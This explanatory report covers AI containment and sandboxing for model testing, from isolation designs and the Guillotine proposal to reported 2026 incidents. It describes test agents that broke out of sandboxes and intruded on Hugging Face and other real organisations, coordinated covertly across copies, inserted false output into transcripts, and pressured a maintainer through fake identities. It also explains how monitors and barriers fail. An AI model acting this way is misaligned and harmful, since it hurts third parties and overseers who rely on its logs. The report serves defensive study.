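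The 2017 guidelines give examples of light, medium and heavy containment. Firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes are light measures. Medium measures include specialized hardware, a second set of supervisors who practise with drills, and steps to prevent the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy measures include putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach and using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them but slows computation enormously.

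This classification is most useful for predicting what developers will accept. Babcock and colleagues expect teams in a competitive field to reject heavy measures for fear of falling behind, but think responsible teams would accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. But a measure's cost is a poor guide to its strength. A file format that can hold only weights is nearly free and removes a class of attacks, while a remote data centre is very expensive and does nothing to protect the logs.

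The same isolation measure can slow some tasks noticeably and others hardly at all. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example in *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its testing software. A simple loop that starts one program after another managed about 35 starts a second in a tightly restricted virtual machine, against about 410 in a looser one. The tight version is slower because each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared.

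### What is inside the box today

The 2016 design puts the whole system inside the container, so both its computation and its actions happen there. Most current tests put much less inside the container.

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect, its free testing program. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it on the model's behalf, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

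Inspect uses the sandbox to run the commands a model requests, while the model itself runs outside it on other machines, often those of the company that made it. Suppose the task is to find a file on a mock server. Inspect sends the instructions to the model, which replies with text requesting a command. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and sends the output back to the model as text. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

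The isolation protects the computers on which the researchers run their tests and keeps valuable things out of the program's reach. A program that broke out of the sandbox would not find the weights, because they are on a different system. The log is also kept outside the sandbox. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes a similar division, with approvals, audit logs and recovery data kept outside the container that runs the model's commands.

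METR, whose software builds on Inspect, also keeps the means of calling the model out of the sandbox. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted "runner" that makes every request to the model, and a sandbox that holds neither a key nor an address for the model service. A program that escaped with a key could keep calling the model without going through the runner. Because the sandbox has no key, the researchers can cut the model off by stopping the runner, although any ordinary programs the model had started elsewhere might keep running.

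The arrangement has several weak points. Inspect has to read the sandbox's output, and UK AISI acknowledges that models may in future use this to attack Inspect's own code. The institute was considering defences when it released the tools. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool call runs outside the sandbox by design, in Inspect's main process, and usually only the work the call starts, such as a shell command, runs inside it. A careless tool author could leave that work outside too. Inspect also has a "local" option that uses the same file system as the test. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* recommends this option only for tests that are already inside another sandbox.

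The isolation can also have gaps because some companies that supply models offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the researcher's network rules have no effect. METR advises treating such a tool as network access and leaving it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool. Even a log kept outside the sandbox can record false output, because a model with full control of the sandbox could alter the programs that produce it.

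Containing the weights is harder than containing the model's commands, because the container has to hold the model's entire computation. Babcock and colleagues point out that such a system might exploit a flaw in its own software just by "thinking about" a number that its programmers had not allowed for. If that container failed, the model itself could get out, whereas a failed Inspect sandbox lets out only commands, and the researchers can still stop the model in the ordinary way. But an Inspect sandbox does not protect the servers that hold the weights, so a laboratory that fears theft of the model, or an attack by the model on the machines that run it, needs separate protection for those servers.

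### Tooling, host and network

UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation controls which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the underlying machine or damaging that machine. Network isolation controls what the model can contact.

Separate axes make sense because tests need different kinds of isolation. A written chemistry exam requires no tools, so host isolation matters little, but in a hacking test the model needs tools, so the host and network barriers must be strong. The toolkit offers Docker Compose for getting started, Kubernetes for larger and more complicated environments, and virtual machines through Proxmox for high-risk tests.

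METR allows no internet access by default, and researchers must name what they need. At its "strict" level, a task's author can't grant access, which is set only in the configuration of the whole evaluation. The software also won't start a run if it can't apply one of the strict controls. This is a sensible precaution, because a busy researcher can't easily tell a sandbox that has silently dropped a control from one that works.

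METR warns that its network rules generally don't stop a program from sending data to a permitted site, so even a short list of permitted sites can allow leaks. METR's proxy, a program that relays and checks web traffic, can allow reading and forbid most uploading, but a program can still send information in the address of a page it requests. Lampson's program could similarly pass a few bits to its owner through the bill.

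### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

The main question on the host axis is what handles the program's requests to the operating system. Code that takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls everything running on it.

| Boundary | Kernel that serves the program | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software container | The host's own kernel | A flaw in that kernel can expose the host |
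| Container with a substitute kernel, such as gVisor | A program that imitates a kernel | Some software won't run |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel inside the machine | Flaws in the virtualization software; some loss of speed |
| Separate physical computer | A separate kernel on its own processor | Expensive, harder to reset, and still exposed through its network and firmware |

Ordinary containers are popular because they start quickly and run almost anything, but they are no longer a comfortable choice for containing strong models. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that Claude Mythos Preview saturated their public set of container breakouts. They had planted the flaws that the model exploited, so the result doesn't show that it could escape from a well-configured container. They also ran each container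 inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still in a sandbox.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are an exception to these choices. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues worried that GPU drivers are very complicated and need deep access to the hardware. None of the hardened environments METR offers can give a task access to a GPU, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container. If such a task also involves untrusted code, METR recommends compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or by moving the task to dedicated machines.

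### The Guillotine proposal

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware designed to contain the model itself. A hypervisor, the software that creates and controls virtual machines, normally shares a processor with the programs it supervises, so traces of its activity in shared components can leak to them. A hostile model might use these traces to learn how its containment works.

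Guillotine would put the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power, and the model's cores would have no wiring that let them do the same to the hypervisor. The hardware would also prevent the model from creating new executable code, so it couldn't reprogram itself. To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model would have to leave a request in shared memory. The hypervisor would examine and log the request and carry it out if it was reasonable.

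The design has six levels of isolation. At the "standard" level the model works normally under these rules, and on "probation" it has fewer permissions or more logging. A "severed" model has no inputs or outputs, but its memory stays powered so that researchers can examine it. An "offline" machine has no power and is physically disconnected. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and "immolation" destroys the equipment, for example by fire or flooding.

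Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to relax it, but only three to tighten it. The software can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it, and the machine goes offline if it loses contact with the control console. To get the isolation relaxed, a model would have to persuade five administrators. It would also have to persuade five to block a move to a stricter level, since any three it hadn't persuaded could still order one. If a model had a 20% chance of persuading each administrator, and the chances were independent, it would persuade five or more about 0.5% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, because an argument that works on one engineer may well work on others.

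Guillotine comes closer than ordinary sandboxes to meeting the requirements for trustworthy logs and tripwires, because the observer can see everything while staying invisible to the model. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector that would recognise misbehaviour as a black box that someone else will supply, though it may be the hardest part to build. They describe a design but don't report a working machine, and they say that any discussion of containing AGI is speculative while no AGI exists. Guillotine would also need new processors, and they want regulators to require it for dangerous models, presumably because few companies would buy it otherwise.

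### Grading a sandbox

Laboratories have to choose from existing products, which researchers began to compare more systematically in 2026. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five of them on six measures, including how much of the host a program can reach, how much it can learn about the host, and how quickly security fixes arrive.

The type of boundary affected how much a program could learn about the host. In the product based on ordinary containers, the program saw the same kernel version as the host, and 10 of 28 probes revealed something about the host. Two of the three virtual-machine products revealed nothing. But one virtual-machine product, despite its stronger design, had gone at least 471 days without updating its virtualization software, while the container product was up to date.

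Another product had no published security flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this more worrying than reassuring, because they also found no public programme of automated testing and no academic study of it. The lack of published flaws may only mean that nobody had looked for them. They do not rank the products overall, because operators have different needs. Only gVisor passed without reservations on resistance to escape. The study excludes leaks through shared processor hardware, the problem that Guillotine is meant to solve.

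A laboratory can also test the testing software itself. *SandboxEval*, a project covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), runs untrusted code in an AI-safety testing framework and checks for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

A broader method comes from Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*. Their main interest is in robots and industrial systems, but the logic carries over. They grade a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, including containment, observability and reproducibility, as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. The grades are always relative to a claim D that somebody wants to make. If Rel(D) is the set of dimensions the claim depends on, and e(d) is the grade on dimension d, the support for the claim is at most

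L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

Suppose a laboratory claims that its model cannot take over a company network. Its test has strong containment and observability and moderate reproducibility, but the mock network is a weak imitation of a real one. That weakness limits the claim to weak support at best, and better containment would not improve it. For a strong grade on containment, the laboratory must have tested both the boundary and its means of intervening, so a diagram of the firewall is not enough. Under the grading rule, unclear evidence is treated as absent.

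This is good practice, mainly because it prevents a team from hiding one bad gap behind several good scores. Choosing which dimensions a claim depends on still takes judgement. Singh and colleagues also say that the result is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension would not prove that the evidence is sufficient.

### The observers as a channel

Every sandbox has at least one intended output, which is whatever the researchers see. They can open the container, so a system that can influence them could escape in a way the kernel cannot prevent.

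The best-known evidence for this danger is a role-playing game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, played an AI in a box and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let him out. Babcock and colleagues report that he succeeded even though the gatekeepers had money at stake, and that other players later repeated the result.

The game shows little more than that some people will open an imaginary box after a conversation. The players were few, they volunteered, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can check what persuaded them. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a modest sum and releases nothing, whereas a real one would have colleagues, rules and a reason to be afraid. But the game may also understate the danger, because a researcher could face a more persuasive opponent than a human player. Babcock and colleagues call such studies informal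 and note that nobody had explored countermeasures or how an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

Accidents may be the more practical concern. A message could reach a technician who doesn't know why plugging in a particular cable matters. An image could hide text or attack the software that displays it. The 2017 guidelines recommend screening and training the few people who deal directly with the system, and suggest that alarms may have to censor details of what triggered them. Babcock and colleagues think that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and that beyond a higher level, people should handle even its logs with great care.

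### Limiting the output

Yampolskiy proposed restricting the system's output to almost nothing. In the version Babcock and colleagues describe, the system answers a small number of yes-or-no questions, and the container securely shuffles the answers before anyone reads them.

If a researcher gives a system 20 questions with four options each, each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the full set carries at most 40 bits. Ordinary text commonly uses eight bits per character, so 40 bits is enough for only five characters, which would make it very difficult for the system to persuade anyone of anything.

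Shuffling the answers reduces this further. If the questions are yes-or-no and the reader never learns the original order, 20 answers reveal only the number of yeses. That number is between 0 and 20, so it carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. The reader also no longer knows which question got which answer.

The 40-bit maximum holds only if the answers are the sole output. If the system may leave questions blank, each question effectively has five options, and the maximum rises to about 46 bits. If the researcher can also see when each answer arrives, and the system can choose among 16 distinguishable delays, the timing adds four bits per question, or 80 bits per sheet. Trusted software should therefore hold all the answers and release them together at a fixed time. A thousand sheets could carry 40,000 bits, or about 800 words of plain text, if the system could continue a message from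 one sheet to the next. Secure reset and separation between tests prevent this.

Limiting how much information a system can output does not limit how important that information is. Answering "Is it safe to connect this system to the internet?" takes only one bit, and a wrong answer could lead researchers to clear a dangerous system. Researchers who use such a system should ask questions whose answers they can check, or where a wrong answer would do little harm.

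This protection would severely limit what the researchers could get out of the system. A 200-line program with 40 characters per line takes up 64,000 bits without compression, so a system limited to 40 bits per session would need 1,600 sessions to output it. The researchers would see that an answer was wrong, but not how the system had arrived at it, whether it had nearly succeeded, or whether better instructions would have helped. Elicitation depends on these details. Automated checks could read the full record inside the container and pass out only a verdict, but the researchers would then be relying on checks whose mistakes they couldn't see.

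Current practice for testing agents takes the opposite approach. For high-risk runs, METR advises adding a human approver who reviews the model's commands as they happen and can end the run. This person can judge what the model is doing within the limits set by isolation. The reviewer also reads far more than 40 bits of the model's output and can approve its next step.

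## How isolation fails in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each discovered that models had acted on real systems outside their tests. OpenAI's sandboxes relied on software with undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that the company believed was closed. The UK institute had deliberately given its models internet access but had not expected them to use it against real people.

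All three were testing how well models can break into computers, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because the filters would have hidden that ability. This left the sandbox to prevent harm that the filters help prevent when the public uses the same models.

### A barrier with an unknown flaw

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent, OpenAI's term for a running copy of a model together with its scaffold, worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal package service. Many sandboxes shared this service, and it could fetch software libraries from the internet.

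According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began using previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet on 8 July. They used credentials that some Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, along with further flaws, to get into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available.

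Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents first reached the internet from these tests.

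OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
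| 27 June | A monitor flagged scanning inside the research network, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitor flagged unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

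OpenAI's response on 5 July was competent by ordinary standards. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the service's developer. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were using it to reach the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but such flaws were still dangerous because every sandbox could reach a service that could reach the internet.

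The rebuild also erased the messages that agents had left for one another, but it could not erase what the research model had learned, because that was stored in the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package service. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become much more common as training went on.

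### Copies that were not separate

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the stored messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

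The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the package service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never took part. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a forum post by one of the investigators, adds that the agents used several channels and had set up at least one board before this one.

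Agents with the same task recognised one another as duplicates and pooled their work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a duplicate with a much larger compute budget. The duplicate sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which delegated work in turn. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success but might produce information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved, even if it ran for a very long time.

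The package service had become a covert channel like Lampson's, but it carried information between copies instead of to an outside owner, which undermines a test in a different way.

A test of separate copies is supposed to show what one copy can do with a stated amount of time and computation. If the copies share their findings, a success may belong to the whole group. The results are also worth less as statistics. Suppose that n runs are equally correlated, with correlation ρ between any two. For estimating an average, they carry as much information as

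n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, that comes to about 20. The 0.05 is invented, since nobody has published the real figure, but a little communication can clearly waste most of a large experiment.

Communication between copies also weakens the barrier. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. That agent could then use the message board to tell all the others how it got out, whereas with properly separated sandboxes it would be outside alone. Separating the copies therefore helps contain them, and it is also necessary for trusting the results.

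The agents also interfered with the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had inserted false output in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt the company observed had changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but a laboratory has to know which logs a model can alter before relying on any of them.

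Incomplete resets also caused trouble. Earlier agents had left secret keys from their break-in in the package service's storage, and nobody had removed them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the keys and used them to regain administrator control without repeating the break-in. They then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

No OpenAI safeguard appears to have ended the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

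The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. They could not read so much text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the range of dates they covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their message count is probably quite reliable because it comes from simple searches of stored data, but their account of the agents' goals depends more on the model's reading of the transcripts.

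### A barrier that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure of its breaches prompted Anthropic to look for its own. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its security tests and began to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found six runs, in three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

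The tests took place in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security tests. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude didn't have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, and it mostly assumed that the real systems it found there were part of the exercise.

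Four of the six runs were part of one incident. The test's fictional company had a name that matched a real website, and Claude attacked the real company when it had trouble reaching the fictional one. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used its credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining incident, Claude could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

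The earliest of these runs took place in April, so at least one breach went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by 30 July, when it published its account. Neither had detected the intrusion. The registry's automatic security checks had removed the harmful package, but this did not lead anyone to the test.

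The evidence had been in Anthropic's own transcripts all along, and the company found it within two days of starting to look. Logs can help reconstruct a breach afterwards, but they can't help stop one unless someone reads them in time.

### Why 1 in 23,500 is not a forecast

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate is not the probability that the next model will reach a real organisation during a test.

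The six runs are not independent, because four came from the same test and depended on the same coincidence of names. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000, and neither count is obviously right.

The total also combines different models, tasks and environments, and most of the runs may have offered little opportunity for this kind of accident. If, for example, only 600 runs had both an open connection and a task that led the model to look for outside targets, the rate in those conditions would be 1 in 100. Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown needed to calculate the real figure.

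The next model will differ from these three, which could raise the rate. Anthropic will presumably have closed the connection by the time it tests that model, which should lower the rate. The review could also have missed some cases, since it counted only those the reviewers recognised.

Even if the rate did carry over, a negligible risk per run could add up to near certainty over a testing programme. A laboratory that made another 141,006 independent runs at the same rate would expect six more intrusions and would have only about a 0.25% chance of having none.

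### Access granted on purpose

The rate was very different in UK AISI's tests, which compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). The testers ran seven models on the ranges, 122 runs in all, with live internet access so that the models could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that the testers had not authorised.

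These actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about one in 12, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 was also one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, so the rate evidently doesn't depend on the model alone.

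In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

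Each agent ran inside a virtual machine. None escaped its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems, and host isolation apparently held throughout. That isolation did not protect the maintainer, because the agent reached him over a connection the testers had given it.

Copies worked together here too. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines do not isolate copies that can all read and write on the same public website.

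The actions began on 25 July, and the institute noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The testing team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the discovery was partly luck. The monitoring was not designed to watch the test, and an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

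Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI released its findings on 4 August and a second independent testing organisation disclosed more cases the same day.

### Tasks that could not be solved

In all three places, some agents went outside the test after failing to make progress inside it. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route.

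OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more computation for reasoning. This complicates elicitation, because allowing a model more computation also gives it more time to examine its sandbox when it is stuck.

In some runs at UK AISI, errors in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been unable to reach the target it was meant to attack.

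A broken task is probably only part of the explanation. UK AISI found that agents went out of bounds in some runs even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. At OpenAI, many agents had already worked out the correct flag by an unintended method, which would have been enough for a passing score. They kept going because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They left the test in pursuit of a better score, as the Mario-playing system did in the 2016 example, and their mistake harmed Hugging Face.

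### Bad construction or unstoppable models

The sandboxes in these incidents may simply have been badly built. Anthropic considers its own case closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's aims and those of its makers. UK AISI had not built a barrier between its agents and the public. OpenAI had one, but gave many agents the same credentials to a service with internet access. It also did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it let the tests continue after an alert. Babcock and colleagues had written ten years earlier that experiments running at the same time should not be able to exchange information.

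One could also conclude that a capable enough system will find a flaw in any sandbox. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated its sandbox, and that the agents got around it by combining flaws nobody knew about. They got around it again within two days of a repair. They also broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which a professional security team was defending.

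The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. None of these incidents involved a sandbox with several independent layers and no shared service, so they do not show whether such a sandbox would have held. Nor has anyone published a count of the sandboxes that did hold. Companies disclose breaches and seldom announce that a test went as planned. (They also can't disclose breaches they haven't noticed, so the missing cases could point either way.)

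Bad construction explains more of what happened, but that is not very reassuring, because these organisations employ security specialists and had every reason to be careful, yet they still left a connection open, shared a credential and misjudged an alert. Such mistakes are normal in any large computer system. For years they did little harm in test environments because the program inside was not searching for them. They can do much more harm when thousands of copies of a program try every route they can find.

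The models' dispositions mattered too. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This measure is easy to apply, but the evidence for it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. Anthropic similarly thinks that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

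Instructions are useful, but the OpenAI case shows the risk of relying on them. The agents were told that they had to use one particular flaw and would fail if they used anything else. They discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. UK AISI advises that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", which is the safer assumption when nobody yet understands the model.

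### Repairs

OpenAI began its repairs on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym from running, requiring every workload in the affected research environment to use a small virtual machine, and initially denying those workloads all outbound network access. It then removed the package service from that environment. It also locked away the research model's weights and paused some training.

OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that any single part may fail. Untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the larger group of computers. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service that specific work requires. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, much as Babcock and colleagues suggested in 2017, and is regularly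 using its own models to attack the sandboxes. Regular attacks are worthwhile because several small changes that nobody thought were related to security can make a secure environment insecure within months.

Anthropic's fixes mainly address its mistaken beliefs about the environment. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check more rigorously what its outside partners have built. It notes that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the open connection. Such a check is easy to run. Before the model starts, an ordinary program in the sandbox can try to contact the outside world, and the test goes ahead only if every attempt fails.

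UK AISI will now require testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is equipping its cyber ranges with the finer network controls it already used in its other tests, and with monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that every task can be solved in the intended way. The institute still wants realistic tests, and some conflict between realism and containment will remain. Testers can't see what a model would do with internet access if it has none, so they may have to build imitations of the websites and people that a real attacker would encounter.

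All of these plans include better monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning and actions whenever they use tools in training or testing. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied that incident closely and used it to improve its monitoring, so the claim is weaker evidence about a future breach that looks different.

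An alert also does little good if the person who receives it lets the run continue. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the right test and knew that agents were using the package service to communicate, but they decided to let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds.

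## What a sandboxed run shows about capability

When the isolation holds, researchers get a record of what a program did in a particular set of tests. This record can show that the program is dangerous much more easily than that it is harmless.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

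That one success was enough for the testers to conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. The nine failures show that it is unreliable, but they don't cast doubt on the conclusion. Ten failures would have proved much less, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

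A successful run proves only that the algorithm can do what the test required. Kimi K3 succeeded on a simulated network that had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and whose builders had deliberately included a working route. Its success therefore does not show that it could take over a bank's network.

A failed run does not prove that a model lacks the ability, because the model may have misunderstood the instructions, run out of time, lacked a tool, refused the task or underperformed on purpose. *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example from mathematics. After two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem, Epoch AI tried the problem on other models in its own scaffold. Three of them could solve it at least some of the time, and they presumably had this ability before anyone looked for it.

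### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation removes the other explanations for failure one at a time, usually beginning with the cheapest.

The first step is to improve the prompt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using the developer's prompt for mathematics problems. The prompt contained no mathematics but asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

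Next, researchers give the model tools and a way to keep track of its work. They also try to prevent refusals. Like the testers in the July incidents, CAISI switched off the companies' outer filters when it measured the capabilities of American models.

If the model still fails, researchers can train a copy further on examples of similar tasks done well. This training may add a new ability instead of revealing one the model already had. If a few examples are enough, the ability was probably already there. The distinction matters less for a model with public weights, since anyone can download it and do the same training.

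Repeated attempts also make success more likely, just as many agents are more likely than one to escape a sandbox. At Kimi K3's observed success rate of 10%, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. That figure is relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the single-attempt rate matters more if the first failure would alert the defenders.

Finally, researchers can allow each attempt more time and computation. All these choices can be combined in endless ways, so researchers can try only some of the possible elicitation methods. If S(e) is the score a model would achieve with method e, its full capability is the maximum of S(e) over every possible method. Every valid score is therefore a lower bound on that capability, apart from the effect of lucky runs in a small test, and it doesn't show how much higher the maximum is.

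### One model and two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many moves the player needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

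| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold using OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard scaffold carries forward notes that the model saves. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, and it cost less at every level of effort.

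OpenAI had already investigated the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a larger gain.

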